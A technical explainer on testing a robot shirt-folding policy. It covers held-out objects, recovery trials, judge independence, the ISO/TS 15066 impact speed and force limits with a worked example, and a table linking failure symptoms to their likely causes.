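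The test should include some shirts that appear in neither the policy's nor the value function's training data, to show whether the policy has learned to fold shirts in general or only the ones in its data. It should also include familiar objects, because some faults may appear only under normal conditions. On one simulated task in the Toyota study, a fine-tuned policy stayed in its starting pose throughout 89 of 200 attempts under normal conditions, but the researchers did not see this fault after they changed the conditions.

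Some attempts should also begin with a mistake, such as a badly tangled shirt. *RePO-VLA*'s benchmark tests recovery only after confirming that something has gone wrong. Otherwise, a policy that makes fewer mistakes because it grasps better could appear to be better at recovering from them.

The judges should not be the people who labelled the training data. An annotator who passed loosely folded shirts in the training data may have taught the policy to produce them, and would pass them again in the test. In the Toyota study, separate reviewers rechecked about 27 per cent of nearly 2,700 real attempts and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3 per cent of cases. So even with careful judges, a difference of one or two percentage points between policies may come from the judging.

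### Limits on speed and force

A robot with a high success rate can still be unsafe to stand beside. A major 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated much of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO 13482, which covers personal-care robots, fits a home laundry robot more closely.

ISO/TS 15066 limits the force on a trapped hand or chest to 140 newtons, and allows twice as much for a brief impact if the person can move away. It converts the impact limit into a speed by treating the body as a mass on a spring:

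$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_{\mathrm{body}}}+\frac{1}{m_{\mathrm{robot}}}$$

For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness *k* of 25,000 newtons per metre. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kilograms may therefore move at up to 0.84 metres per second. If a higher guidance weight speeds the arm up from 0.7 to 1.0 metres per second, the predicted impact force rises from 233 to 333 newtons, above the 280-newton limit. Pressure has separate limits, which matter when the robot holds something with a hard edge. Neither set of limits covers heat hazards such as hot coffee.

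The robot's safety controller should enforce the limits, whatever the policy outputs, but this enforcement can hide a problem during the sweep. If the controller caps the speed at 0.8 metres per second, the measured speed may look the same at every high weight while the policy commands higher and higher speeds. Testers should therefore log the policy's commands as well as the robot's motion.

### From symptom to cause

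| Symptom | Likely causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| All three label settings behave alike | The network ignores the label, or the recordings are equally good | Show people positive and negative clips without their labels. If they can see a difference in quality, the network is missing it. |
| The positive label does worse than the negative one | Lucky actions got positive labels, or the label tracks who was in control | Compare the labels within the robot's own attempts. If the later results of positive actions are no better there, the labels are at fault. |
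| Success falls as *w* rises | Guidance is overshooting, or the label favours bad actions | Retrain with a stricter threshold and run at *w* = 1. If success holds up, guidance is the likelier cause. |
| Throughput rises but success falls | The failure penalty is too small, or the value function misses the risk | Relabel the risky shortcuts with a larger penalty. If they stay positive, the value function is missing the risk. |
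| Success falls on held-out objects | The network memorised a few positive examples, or the objects are hard for any policy | Run the same objects without the label. If only the positive label does badly, suspect memorisation. |
| Force rises but success does not change | The weight is too high, or the hardware has changed | Repeat at *w* = 0 and compare with the earlier log. If force has risen there too, inspect the hardware. |
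| A new policy does worse than the last one | Retraining made it worse, or the test conditions changed | Rerun the old policy from the same starting positions. If it has also got worse, the conditions changed. |
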